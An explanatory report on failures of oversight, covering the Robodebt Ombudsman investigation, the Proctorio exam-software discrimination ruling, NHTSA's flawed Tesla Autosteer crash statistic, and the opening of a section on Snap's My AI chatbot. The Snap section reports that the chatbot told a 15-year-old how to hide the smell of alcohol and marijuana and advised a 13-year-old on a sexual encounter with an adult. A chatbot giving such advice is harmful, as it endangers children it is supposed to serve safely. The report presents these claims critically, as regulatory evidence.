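The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The false explanation was that Human Services had changed the scheme in response to the earlier concerns, so the 2014 advice no longer applied. Social Services did not send the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the same scheme.

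The Ombudsman's office therefore had the 2014 advice more than five weeks before it published its report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports the Royal Commission testimony of Louise Macleod, who had led the office's requests for information. She said her office would have publicly called for the scheme to be scrapped if it had received the legal advice she was shown at the hearing. The article also reports that the documents included 2014 emails that were new to her. Those emails might have led the office to make that call, but the advice it did receive already gave it strong reason to doubt the scheme.

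Human Services withheld evidence too. The Royal Commission found that the department's chief lawyer knew of internal legal advice that the Ombudsman had requested and did nothing to ensure he received it. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, stopped staff from answering a colleague's request for legal advice because she was concerned the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

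In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because her key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. It found that Campbell and the chief lawyer had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### Changes to the draft

Auditors normally show their draft to the body they are auditing so that it can correct mistakes. Glenn's office sent its draft to Social Services on 10 March. The draft raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version did not, according to The New Daily (2023). Emails published by the Royal Commission show that Campbell told the Ombudsman's office she was concerned about such comments and wanted them removed, according to RNA News' *Email reveals top bureaucrat pressed ombudsman to delete comments questioning robodebt's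 legality*.

The emails do not prove that her request caused the deletion. Glenn also had the new legal advice and Pratt's letter, and the Royal Commission found that he gave the letter substantial weight. But readers in 2017 could not have known that the office had written down its doubts. If Glenn had published a list of the substantive changes he made after the departments commented, readers could have seen which changes corrected factual errors and which removed concerns.

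The Royal Commission also blamed Glenn. According to the Canberra Times, the commission found that the legal doubts should have been obvious to him, and that he failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by neither obtaining nor recommending outside legal advice. His silence gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

### How the scheme ended

On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn published, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in a single case that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor changed the scheme.

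The Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, and Human Services replied that it used the best available evidence. In April 2019 Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). He was checking whether the departments had carried out Glenn's recommendations, none of which was to stop averaging.

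Lawyers Weekly reports that the Solicitor-General gave his advice that September. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These figures come from the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The number of victims is probably higher than 381,000 because some people had not yet repaid anything. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to settle a claim that followed the Royal Commission.

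### What would have exposed the flaw

Recalculating a random sample of debts would have taken little work. If only one averaged debt in ten was wrong, a sample of 50 would have contained no wrong debts about once in 200 tries. Even a sample of 200 would have been only 1 percent of the cases that staff used to investigate each year, and the department could still compel employers to provide payroll records. The sample would have shown how often the debts were wrong, and anyone calling them accurate would then have had to give an error rate.

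A sample could not have settled the legal question, since a department might lack the authority to raise a debt even if the amount is correct. To answer that question, Glenn could have asked an independent lawyer whether an annual average can prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. He already had the legislation and the description of the scheme that the lawyer would have needed. He could also have asked Human Services for every tribunal ruling on averaging, which might have revealed the March decision before he published.

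The Ombudsman could compel officials to produce documents and answer questions on oath. Glenn's report instead describes meetings, briefings and access to documents, and in it he thanks Human Services for its "cooperation and assistance". A formal demand would have made it riskier for officials to withhold evidence, but only the evidence it covered. A demand for the legal advice alone would have produced the two documents his office eventually received. Exposing the false explanation also required the instructions given to the lawyers, or an interview with the lawyer who had worked on both pieces of advice.

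### Glenn's account and the later reforms

According to The New Daily, Glenn told the Royal Commission that his team had doubts about the advice and that he should have referred the matter to the tribunal in 2017. The admission is believable because it reflects badly on him. He could have made the referral without the missing documents, so the deception only partly explains why the report did not address legality.

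The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the law require department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It also proposed giving the Ombudsman a new power to obtain information, modelled on one the Auditor-General holds, and keeping a log of the Ombudsman's communications with departments under investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

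A legal duty to assist should make officials less willing to hide a document they know is relevant. Another recommendation is that each department's legal division oversee its responses. This depends more on the people involved, since Human Services' chief lawyer already knew about advice that the Ombudsman never received.

The Royal Commission also wanted departments to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Enough about Robodebt was already public for experts to object. The barrister Peter Hanks questioned the legality of averaging at a conference in July 2017, and Campbell received a summary of his arguments that evening. Human Services did not seek outside legal advice in response.

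## Exam software at a Dutch university and the burden of proof

Robodebt left people to prove that they did not owe the money the Australian government demanded. Under European equality law, by contrast, once someone shows facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation they accuse has to disprove it. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, was the first person to shift the burden of proof in this way over an algorithm before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, though she lost the main part of her case.

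Pocornie was taking a master's degree in bioinformatics in 2020-21, when the pandemic led VU to hold most exams online. To deter cheating, VU used Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams. Before a student could see the questions, the program ran a face-detection algorithm, which checks whether an image contains a face but not whose face it is. Pocornie said she often got the messages "face not found" or "room too dark", and the program shut her out of exams she had already started. Proctorio worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023).

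VU denied that the software discriminated, so Pocornie went to the Institute with the support of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group. The Institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, as Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* explains. In December 2022 the Institute decided that Pocornie had raised a presumption of discrimination. In October 2023 it decided that VU had disproved that presumption but had discriminated against her in handling her complaint.

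### How the burden shifts

Under EU law, a person who alleges discrimination must first establish a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to succeed if it goes unanswered. The burden of proof then moves to the other side, as *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) describes. An organisation accused of indirect discrimination can show that its practice did not cause the disadvantage, or justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If the evidence is inconclusive, whichever side has the burden at that stage loses.

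The first step is often the hardest because, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, indirect discrimination can remain hidden. A student sees the error messages on her own screen but not on anyone else's.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1989, in a case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss, summarised in the Czech government's case-law database (Úřad vlády ČR, *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*). Danfoss added individual supplements to basic pay for mobility, training and length of service. A union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. The women could not show why, because the way Danfoss ran the system meant no employee could tell why her pay differed from a colleague's.

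The court ruled that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. A woman bringing a claim has to show only that women earn less than men on average, across a relatively large number of employees. The court reasoned that requiring more would leave her without effective legal protection. Without this rule, an employer could defeat most claims by keeping its system obscure. The people who complained about Apple Card's credit limits faced a similar problem, because they had no right to an explanation.

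### What raised the presumption against VU

The Institute relied on two facts. Pocornie and VU agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her, and academic research showed that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translation of the Institute's press release, the Institute reasoned that Pocornie had no effective opportunity to examine the software and that, under Court of Justice rulings in similar cases, a person in that position may rely on more general data.

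One reason for the difference in performance is that developers may train an algorithm mainly on pictures of light-skinned people, according to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study the Institute commissioned.

Pocornie's evidence was less direct than the Danish union's evidence against Danfoss. The union had average pay from the company itself, while Pocornie had research on face detection in general, and Proctorio's algorithm could have been better than most. But she could not test it, and VU was much better placed to find out, so the Institute had good reason to ask VU for an answer.

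VU's first answer was weak. It had asked Proctorio, which said an outside firm had found no sign of discrimination, but the firm's study was secret. VU also argued from the software's session logs that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble logging in or an exceptional number of restarts. The Institute found these data incomplete because VU had not sufficiently compared her with other students.

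VU also suggested that an unstable internet connection was a better explanation, and pointed out that nobody else had made a similar complaint, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). As with New York's hiring tools, the lack of complaints proves little, because a student who has to move a lamp to get into an exam may never learn that her classmates didn't have to.

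The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence.

### Why the Institute accepted the second answer

VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, according to the *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Bits of Freedom reviewed the report at the Racism and Technology Center's request and argued that it did not prove the software treated people equally.

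The Institute ruled that VU had shown that Pocornie, at least, "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). In one exam she had taken longer to pass the checks and had to restart, but the Institute attributed this to causes other than skin colour, such as a poor connection or her glasses. VU therefore didn't have to justify using the software.

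Proctorio wrote in a blog post, *Response to RTL Nieuws*, that VU's investigation covered 15 exams and that Pocornie had entered each within a minute, except for one delay of two minutes. On that occasion, she and a support agent had concluded in an online chat that her glasses were the problem, and she got in after adjusting or removing them. The program opens such a chat automatically when a student fails the webcam check. Proctorio had no chat transcripts from her other exams, so it inferred that she had passed the check each time in at most two attempts.

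The Institute added that its judgment did not rule out discrimination by Proctorio or similar software "in other situations". This qualification, like NHTSA's caveat about Tesla's Autopilot, is missing from the headlines, which reported that the software or its use had not been discriminatory.

### What log-in times can and cannot measure

Log-in times measure only part of what Pocornie complained about. If she switched on a lamp before opening an exam, the software would have recorded a quick, successful log-in, which would not show whether she could have got in without the lamp. Log-in times also leave out interruptions after an exam has begun. VU did count restarts, but a restart can follow a dropped connection as well as a failure to detect a face. If most restarts came from bad connections, they would tend to obscure any difference in face detection.

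One student's record is also too short to reveal a difference in failure rates. Suppose the software fails to detect light-skinned students in 5 percent of log-ins and dark-skinned students in 10 percent, and each log-in is independent. The table shows how often a student would have trouble over 15 exams.

| Failures in 15 log-ins | Light-skinned student | Dark-skinned student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 21% |
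| One | 37% | 34% |
| Two or more | 17% | 45% |

An investigator can learn almost nothing from a student with a single failure, because that result is about as likely if the software treats everyone equally as if it fails dark-skinned students twice as often. If Proctorio's description is right, Pocornie had one notable delay in 15 exams, so her record would be of little help in telling which is true.

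Complainants face the reverse problem, which is just as serious. If the software did fail dark-skinned students twice as often, about half of their failures would have happened anyway, and a reliable average could not show whether a particular student's failure was one of those. Weerts makes the general point that accuracy for a group does not establish how reliable a prediction is for one of its members.

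Since the burden of proof had shifted, a record consistent with discrimination should not have been enough to clear VU. The explanations for particular incidents therefore mattered more than the comparison with other students. The explanation about the glasses is fairly good evidence, because it dates from the exam and, according to Proctorio, Pocornie agreed with it at the time.

But glasses and skin colour can both contribute to the same failure. Suppose the software scores each image out of 100 and counts 60 or more as a face. In the same dim room, a white student scores 85 and a Black student scores 70. Glare from glasses takes 15 points off each score, so the white student passes with 70 and the Black student fails with 55. She takes off her glasses and gets in, and the support agent records that the glasses were to blame. That is true, but the white student passed with glasses on. To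 rule out an effect of skin colour, VU would have had to compare Pocornie with white students who wore glasses in similar light.

### Who was compared, and who could check

VU's comparison covered students who took the same exams, according to Times Higher Education. Neither the university's public statement on the ruling nor Proctorio's post gives the number of students or their skin colour. If VU did not know which of the other students had dark skin, it could find out whether Pocornie's experience was unusual, but not whether dark-skinned students fared worse as a group.

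The number of students matters because a specialised master's exam may have only a few. If four students in an exam had dark skin, one dropped connection would raise their restart rate by 25 percentage points.

VU had an interest in the result and was also the professor's employer. That does not make the analysis wrong, and the other side was able to read and criticise it. New Yorkers could not do the same with the regression behind the Apple Card finding. The outside study of Proctorio's software was less useful because the company would not share it, even with RTL Nieuws, a Dutch broadcaster that was investigating the software.

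RTL instead ran its own test using a database of photographs. Less than a week before the final ruling, it reported that Proctorio's face detection worked significantly worse on Black faces. Three academics whom RTL consulted agreed, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Virginia Dignum, an expert on the responsible use of AI, said the research confirmed Pocornie's point. Proctorio objected that none of the photographs came from a webcam.

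The objection has some merit, because webcam pictures are often darker and less sharp than other photographs, so failure rates in real exams could be quite different. But poor lighting could widen the gap between groups or narrow it. Proctorio could have settled the point by publishing a test on webcam images, or the study it already had.

VU could also have run a better test without knowing the race of every student. It could have asked volunteers with a range of skin tones to log in from their own rooms, with and without glasses and a lamp, and counted the failures. At the rates in the table, 1,500 log-ins by each group would produce about 75 failures among light-skinned volunteers and 150 among dark-skinned ones. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a gap unless a few people accounted for most of the failures.

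### One student's exams or the software as a whole

Bits of Freedom criticised the Institute for examining only Pocornie's case and not how the software worked in general. The Institute's approach was defensible because Pocornie had complained about what happened to her. If the software did not disadvantage her, VU had not discriminated against her by using it, even if it disadvantaged others.

Still, the presumption of discrimination rested on research about dark-skinned people in general, and VU rebutted it with an account of one student's exams. Danfoss had to defend its pay practice, but VU could win by explaining a handful of incidents. The Institute never decided whether Proctorio detects dark-skinned faces less reliably, the question that had made the case important to other students. Its finding about Pocornie's own exams may be correct, although the evidence about the lamp leaves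 more doubt than the evidence about the glasses.

### Seven months without an answer

The Institute did not criticise VU for failing to test the software before using it. It accepted that the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information, according to *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, an article in VU's independent newspaper, Ad Valvas. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then education minister, had put more responsibility on universities, telling parliament in written answers that institutions had to provide an environment free from discrimination and racism (Dijkgraaf, 2022).

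The Institute was stricter about how VU handled the complaint. VU had taken seven months to start dealing with it, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes this part of the ruling more mildly, as a finding that the university had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care".

Both sides may also have lost useful evidence because of the delay. Soon after the complaint, VU could have asked Pocornie to log in from the same room on the same computer, first with the lamp and then without it. An hour of these tests might have revealed more about her case than a later analysis of the logs.

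### Responses to the ruling

VU apologised to Pocornie and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly. Pocornie was disappointed that the Institute had not ruled on anti-cheating software in general. She told the news site Nu.nl it remained a fact that she had needed a light in her face during exams and her white fellow students had not. She also said that her case had prompted educational institutions to think harder about whether their technology worked for everyone.

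Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the ruling showed how hard it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates, even with extensive research on face detection and dark skin. In a harsher response, *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, the human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow (2023) accused the Institute of dismissing Pocornie's experience in favour of more "neutral" explanations, and of excusing a university that had made no effort to investigate the software. Her second criticism is stronger, because neutral explanations can be true.

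Proctorio ended its contract with VU. In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, its chief executive, Olsen, said the company did so because the university had handled the discrimination complaint carelessly.

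## Tesla's Autosteer and the disputed 40 percent fall in crashes

Like Proctorio with its outside study, the American vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA withheld the data behind a reassuring statistic about Tesla until a data analysis company sued for them.

In January 2017, NHTSA closed its investigation of the fatal Florida crash of May 2016. It reported that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied had fallen by almost 40 percent after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. In 2019, the company that sued for the data found that NHTSA had left out many of the miles the cars drove before installation. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. Neither percentage reliably measures Autosteer's effect on crashes.

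### What Autosteer does and why NHTSA closed the case

Autosteer uses a camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors to find the lane markings and the vehicle ahead, and keeps the car in the centre of its lane. Autosteer and a cruise control that adjusts to traffic make up Autopilot, which Tesla released in October 2015. Many owners received it as a software update. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use Autosteer only on highways and to hold the wheel, but they could switch it on anywhere. If the car did not sense the driver's hands for a while, it displayed a warning. It sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, then began to slow down if the driver did nothing for another five seconds.

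NHTSA's investigation covered 43,781 cars from model years 2014 to 2016 and did not identify a "safety-related defect trend". The agency tested the brakes, reviewed other Autopilot crashes and examined how Tesla kept drivers attentive. The truck in Florida should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, so he had probably been distracted for an unusually long time. NHTSA considered such lapses uncommon but foreseeable, which mattered legally because a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a defect.

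NHTSA therefore ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had allowed for drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. In September 2016 the company had also changed the software so that drivers who ignored the warnings lost Autosteer until their next trip. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to address the risk.

### How a crash rate became a safety claim

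Near the end of its report, NHTSA compared how often airbags went off before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, using counts and mileage that Tesla supplied. Airbags go off only in fairly serious crashes.

crash rate = airbag deployments ÷ millions of miles driven

before installation: 86 ÷ 64.8 = 1.3

after installation: 192 ÷ 235.9 = 0.8

NHTSA published the two rates and described the change as a drop of "almost 40 percent". It did not publish the four totals, which come from the spreadsheet it later had to release. It explained in a footnote that the rates covered all miles, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

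That footnote should have made readers suspicious of the size of the drop. Suppose drivers use Autosteer for a quarter of their miles and crashes are spread evenly over all miles. Even if Autosteer prevented every crash while it was on, the overall rate would fall by only 25 percent. A fall of nearly 40 percent would need heavier use or some other cause.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted NHTSA's sentence about the drop on the day the report came out, and Bloomberg ran the headline "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". After a driver using Autopilot died in California in March 2018, Tesla said the US government had found that the first version of Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. NHTSA had reported only a difference between two crash rates, which Tesla was now attributing to Autopilot.

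NHTSA contradicted Tesla that May. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, the agency called its work a "cursory comparison" that "did not evaluate whether Autosteer was engaged" and did not assess how effective Autosteer was. Investigators had been checking whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, because a higher rate could have been a reason to investigate further. A rough calculation is sensible for that purpose, but NHTSA had left the public claim uncorrected for more than 15 months.

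### The lawsuit for the data

Quality Control Systems Corp., the Maryland company that asked for the data, had criticised NHTSA before and declared no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors. It filed a freedom of information request in February 2017 and sued in June after getting no decision. NHTSA then refused the request, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion against the agency, government lawyers released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company published its reanalysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019.

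The fear of competitive harm is hard to justify. The data consisted largely of mileage readings and airbag deployments up to July 2016, which could not have shown a rival carmaker how Autosteer worked. Tesla did not publicly object to the data's release.

An outsider needed the separate record for each car to see which miles were missing. Publishing the four totals in 2017 would have made the finding look stronger without exposing this problem. A standard calculation from those totals puts the fall between about 21 and 52 percent, which seems to rule out chance.

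### How missing miles inflate a crash rate

Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before a software update and 10,000 miles after it. Ten of them crash in each period, so the update has made no difference. But the records are missing the pre-update mileage for 400 of the cars. An analyst adds up the recorded mileage and counts all the crashes.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
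| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million |
| True rate per million miles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Miles in the records | 6 million | 10 million |
| Calculated rate per million miles | 1.67 | 1.0 |

The calculated rate falls by 40 percent although the actual rate has not changed. The analyst could have avoided the mistake by leaving out the 400 cars. If those cars had four of the ten earlier crashes, the earlier rate would be six crashes in 6 million miles, which is the correct rate of 1.0 per million miles.

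NHTSA made a similar mistake. It had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman, but nobody has shown that Tesla meant to mislead NHTSA, and the redacted parts of Tesla's published reply may contain an explanation. Many cars lacked one or both readings, and for many others the two were far apart. Quality Control Systems Corp. worked out how NHTSA had treated each kind of record.

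| Readings around installation | Cars | Miles counted before installation | Airbag deployments counted before installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical readings | 5,714 | 42.0 million | 32 |
| Two different readings | 8,881 | 22.7 million | 36 |
| Only a reading from after installation | 14,260 | 0 | 15 |
| No readings | 14,791 | 0 | 3 |

The other 135 cars had various incomplete records and made little difference.

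Identical readings give the exact mileage at installation. If a car had readings of 3,000 and 12,000 miles, Tesla installed Autosteer somewhere in the 9,000 miles between, and NHTSA counted those miles in neither period. If the only reading was 12,000 miles, taken after installation, NHTSA treated the car as having driven no miles without Autosteer. It assumed that cars with no readings were sold with Autosteer already installed. That was probably true of most of them, but three had an airbag deployment recorded before installation.

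NHTSA counted 18 of the 86 earlier deployments in cars for which it counted no earlier miles. Leaving out those 18 lowers the earlier rate from 1.3 to about 1.05, even without correcting for the miles between the two readings.

### How much depends on the missing miles

The 14,595 cars in the first two rows of the table had 68 airbag deployments before Autosteer was installed and 109 after. They also drove roughly 58 million miles that could belong to either period. The published totals are detailed enough to test how much those miles could change the result.

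| Period to which the 58 million miles belong | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All after installation | 1.05 | 0.63 | Down about 40% |
| Half before, half after | 0.73 | 0.75 | Roughly level |
| All before installation | 0.55 | 0.94 | Up about 70% |

The same records could therefore support a large fall, a large rise or no change. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, and concluded that NHTSA had undercounted the earlier miles more than the later ones. This finding makes the first row of the table unlikely but does not show which of the other rows is closest to the truth.

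### What the reanalysis cannot show

Only 5,714 cars, 13 percent of the total, have an exact installation mileage, so they are the only ones whose crash rates can be compared without guesswork. Their rate rose from 0.76 airbag deployments per million miles before Autosteer was installed to 1.21 afterward, an increase of 59 percent. This increase does not show that Autosteer made driving 59 percent more dangerous.

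The cars with complete records were probably unlike the rest. After installation, they had 1.21 deployments per million miles, compared with about 0.70 for the other cars. Missing mileage can't explain this difference, because NHTSA tended to undercount the other cars' miles, which would make their rate look too high. Nobody knows why some cars had exact readings. If their owners drove more on city streets, for example, these cars' crash rate might have changed for reasons that didn't apply to the others.

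The data also include only cars that lasted until the update. If an owner wrecked a car beyond repair in early 2015, it never received Autosteer, so its crash is missing from the earlier count, but a car wrecked after the update is still counted. Of the 86 cars with an earlier airbag deployment, 83 were still on the road after installation, as we would expect if the worst earlier crashes were missing. Adding 19 earlier crashes to the complete-record group would erase the increase.

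The size of the increase is also uncertain because there were only 32 deployments before and 64 after. Even if the cars were typical, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 143 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. also ran a regression that controlled for mileage, and it again associated Autosteer with more crashes. But the regression also implied that cars were less likely to crash the more miles they drove, an odd result that led the company to question whether even the complete records were accurate.

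NHTSA could have gathered better evidence by checking whether the crash rate also changed over the same period in Teslas of the same models and years sold without Autopilot. If it also fell by 40 percent, Autosteer was not the cause. An insurance industry study cited in the reanalysis found that collision claims were 13 percent less frequent with Autopilot enabled, but it found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. This is some evidence of a benefit, though a much smaller one than Tesla advertised.

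Tesla replied to the reanalysis that the data represented only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by 2019, according to Insurance Journal. The same objection would apply to the 40 percent figure, which came from the same data. NHTSA said it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, attributed the mistake to an overworked agency whose "back of the envelope calculation" took on more significance than anyone had intended. This fairly explains the number, but it does not excuse the refusal to release the data for almost two years.

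### Whether the statistic affected the closure

NHTSA may have had good reasons to close the case even though it published a bad statistic. Its conclusion relied on the brake tests, the review of crashes and Tesla's safeguards against inattention, and did not mention the crash rate, so the stated reasons for closing do not depend on the 40 percent figure.

The figure still had some relevance, because NHTSA said in 2018 that a higher crash rate could have led it to investigate further. A careful analyst would have reported that the data could not show whether the rate had risen or fallen. NHTSA might still have closed the case, but with one less reason to feel reassured.

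The judgement about Tesla's safeguards mattered more, and others disputed it early. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, looked into the same Florida crash. In 2017 its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "system safeguards were lacking" and that Autopilot gave drivers too much freedom to look away. In 2020 the NTSB also criticised NHTSA's investigations, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's Autopilot And NHTSA's Investigations Just Got Blasted By The NTSB*. William Wallace of Consumer Reports said that if Tesla would not limit where Autopilot worked and monitor drivers better, NHTSA should force it to.

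### The second investigation

NHTSA had promised in 2017 to monitor the issue. In August 2021, after a series of Tesla crashes involving emergency responders, it began a new investigation, which it later expanded into EA22002. By then carmakers had to report any crash in which a system like Autopilot was on within 30 seconds of the impact, and more than half of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed came from these reports. An agency that promises to reopen a question if new incidents occur needs a way to learn about them.

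The investigators set aside 489 crashes for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without realising it, and the car drifted out of its lane. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part.

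Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all, although they had been passing Tesla's attention checks. In July 2023, a driver in Virginia died after hitting a tractor trailer that was turning across a highway, much as the driver in Florida had seven years earlier.

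NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Other systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed helping, while Autosteer resisted the driver and then switched off, which could discourage people from steering. The agency now criticised the name "Autopilot", which it had excluded from its first investigation.

This time investigators used video and data logs to work out what the driver could have seen and done, rather than simply comparing crash rates. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and mostly only if an airbag or similar device has gone off. Airbags deploy in just 18 percent of the crashes that American police record. Reviewing video and logs can reveal a dangerous pattern even when nobody knows the total number of miles driven.

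In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot, and NHTSA closed EA22002 the following April because of the recall. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient. This conclusion undermines its earlier view that Tesla had dealt with inattentive drivers, although the second investigation drew on far more crashes and covered newer software. It does not contradict the 2017 finding about the brakes. It also does not show that Autosteer raised the overall crash rate, because a system can prevent more crashes than it causes and still have a defect its maker should fix.

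### The recall and the position in 2026

The recall was a software update that added larger warnings, closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for repeated inattention. On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. It knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, in all three groups. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA (2024) could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Drivers also had to turn on one part of the update themselves, and could turn it off while driving.

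The agency asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven with the system in use and without it, separately for cars with and without the update. It would have needed these figures in 2017 to compare crash rates with Autosteer on and off. The inquiry appears to still be open in December 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 99 percent of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026, but this figure does not measure whether the update prevents crashes.

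Tesla no longer includes Autosteer as standard. Since January 2026, American buyers who want a car that steers itself on the highway have had to pay for Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious system that still requires driver supervision, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA is investigating that system too. One inquiry concerns possible traffic violations, and in March the agency expanded another, on how the system handles poor camera visibility. NHTSA (2026) reported that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact.

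Tesla still publishes its own crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. These figures separate miles driven with the system on from miles driven with it off, but they may compare different kinds of driving. Suppose cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers use Autopilot only on highways and do the rest of their driving in cities, cars on Autopilot will crash a fifth as often per mile even if the system prevents no crashes.

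Outsiders still cannot check much of this. In April 2025 a Tesla left a Missouri interstate and hit a guardrail, killing its driver, and local news reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched the crash to a report from Tesla to NHTSA that recorded the system as engaged. Tesla had redacted its account of the crash, so readers cannot tell whether the system contributed to it.

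## Snap's chatbot: two regulators, two conclusions

British and American regulators reached apparently opposite conclusions about My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. In May 2024 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, decided that Snapchat's owner, Snap, had properly assessed the risks of using people's data in the chatbot. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had sent the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's alleged risks and harms to young users.

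Neither agency has published a test of what My AI tells teenagers. The ICO judged a document Snap had written, and the FTC has not made its complaint public.

### What My AI does and why teenagers were a concern

Snap began considering a chatbot in January 2023. It released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all British users on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). When someone sends My AI a message, Snap passes it to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier messages, Snap's own instructions, an indication of whether the user is under 18, and the user's city if Snapchat has access to it. OpenAI's language model writes a reply. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and sends an error message if the reply contains any of them.

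In the seven weeks before My AI's general release, about 35.5 percent of its daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17. A 14-year-old who treats the chatbot as a friend may follow its advice or tell it about her health or sexuality, and Snap generally keeps those messages until she deletes them.

Early tests suggested My AI could give bad advice. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), it told a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and advised a 13-year-old's account on setting the mood for sex with a 31-year-old. Utah's source is a Fast Company article published on 15 March 2023, about two weeks after the chatbot's first release.

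### From the preliminary notice to the decision

British law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, consider whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and list measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the ICO before it starts.

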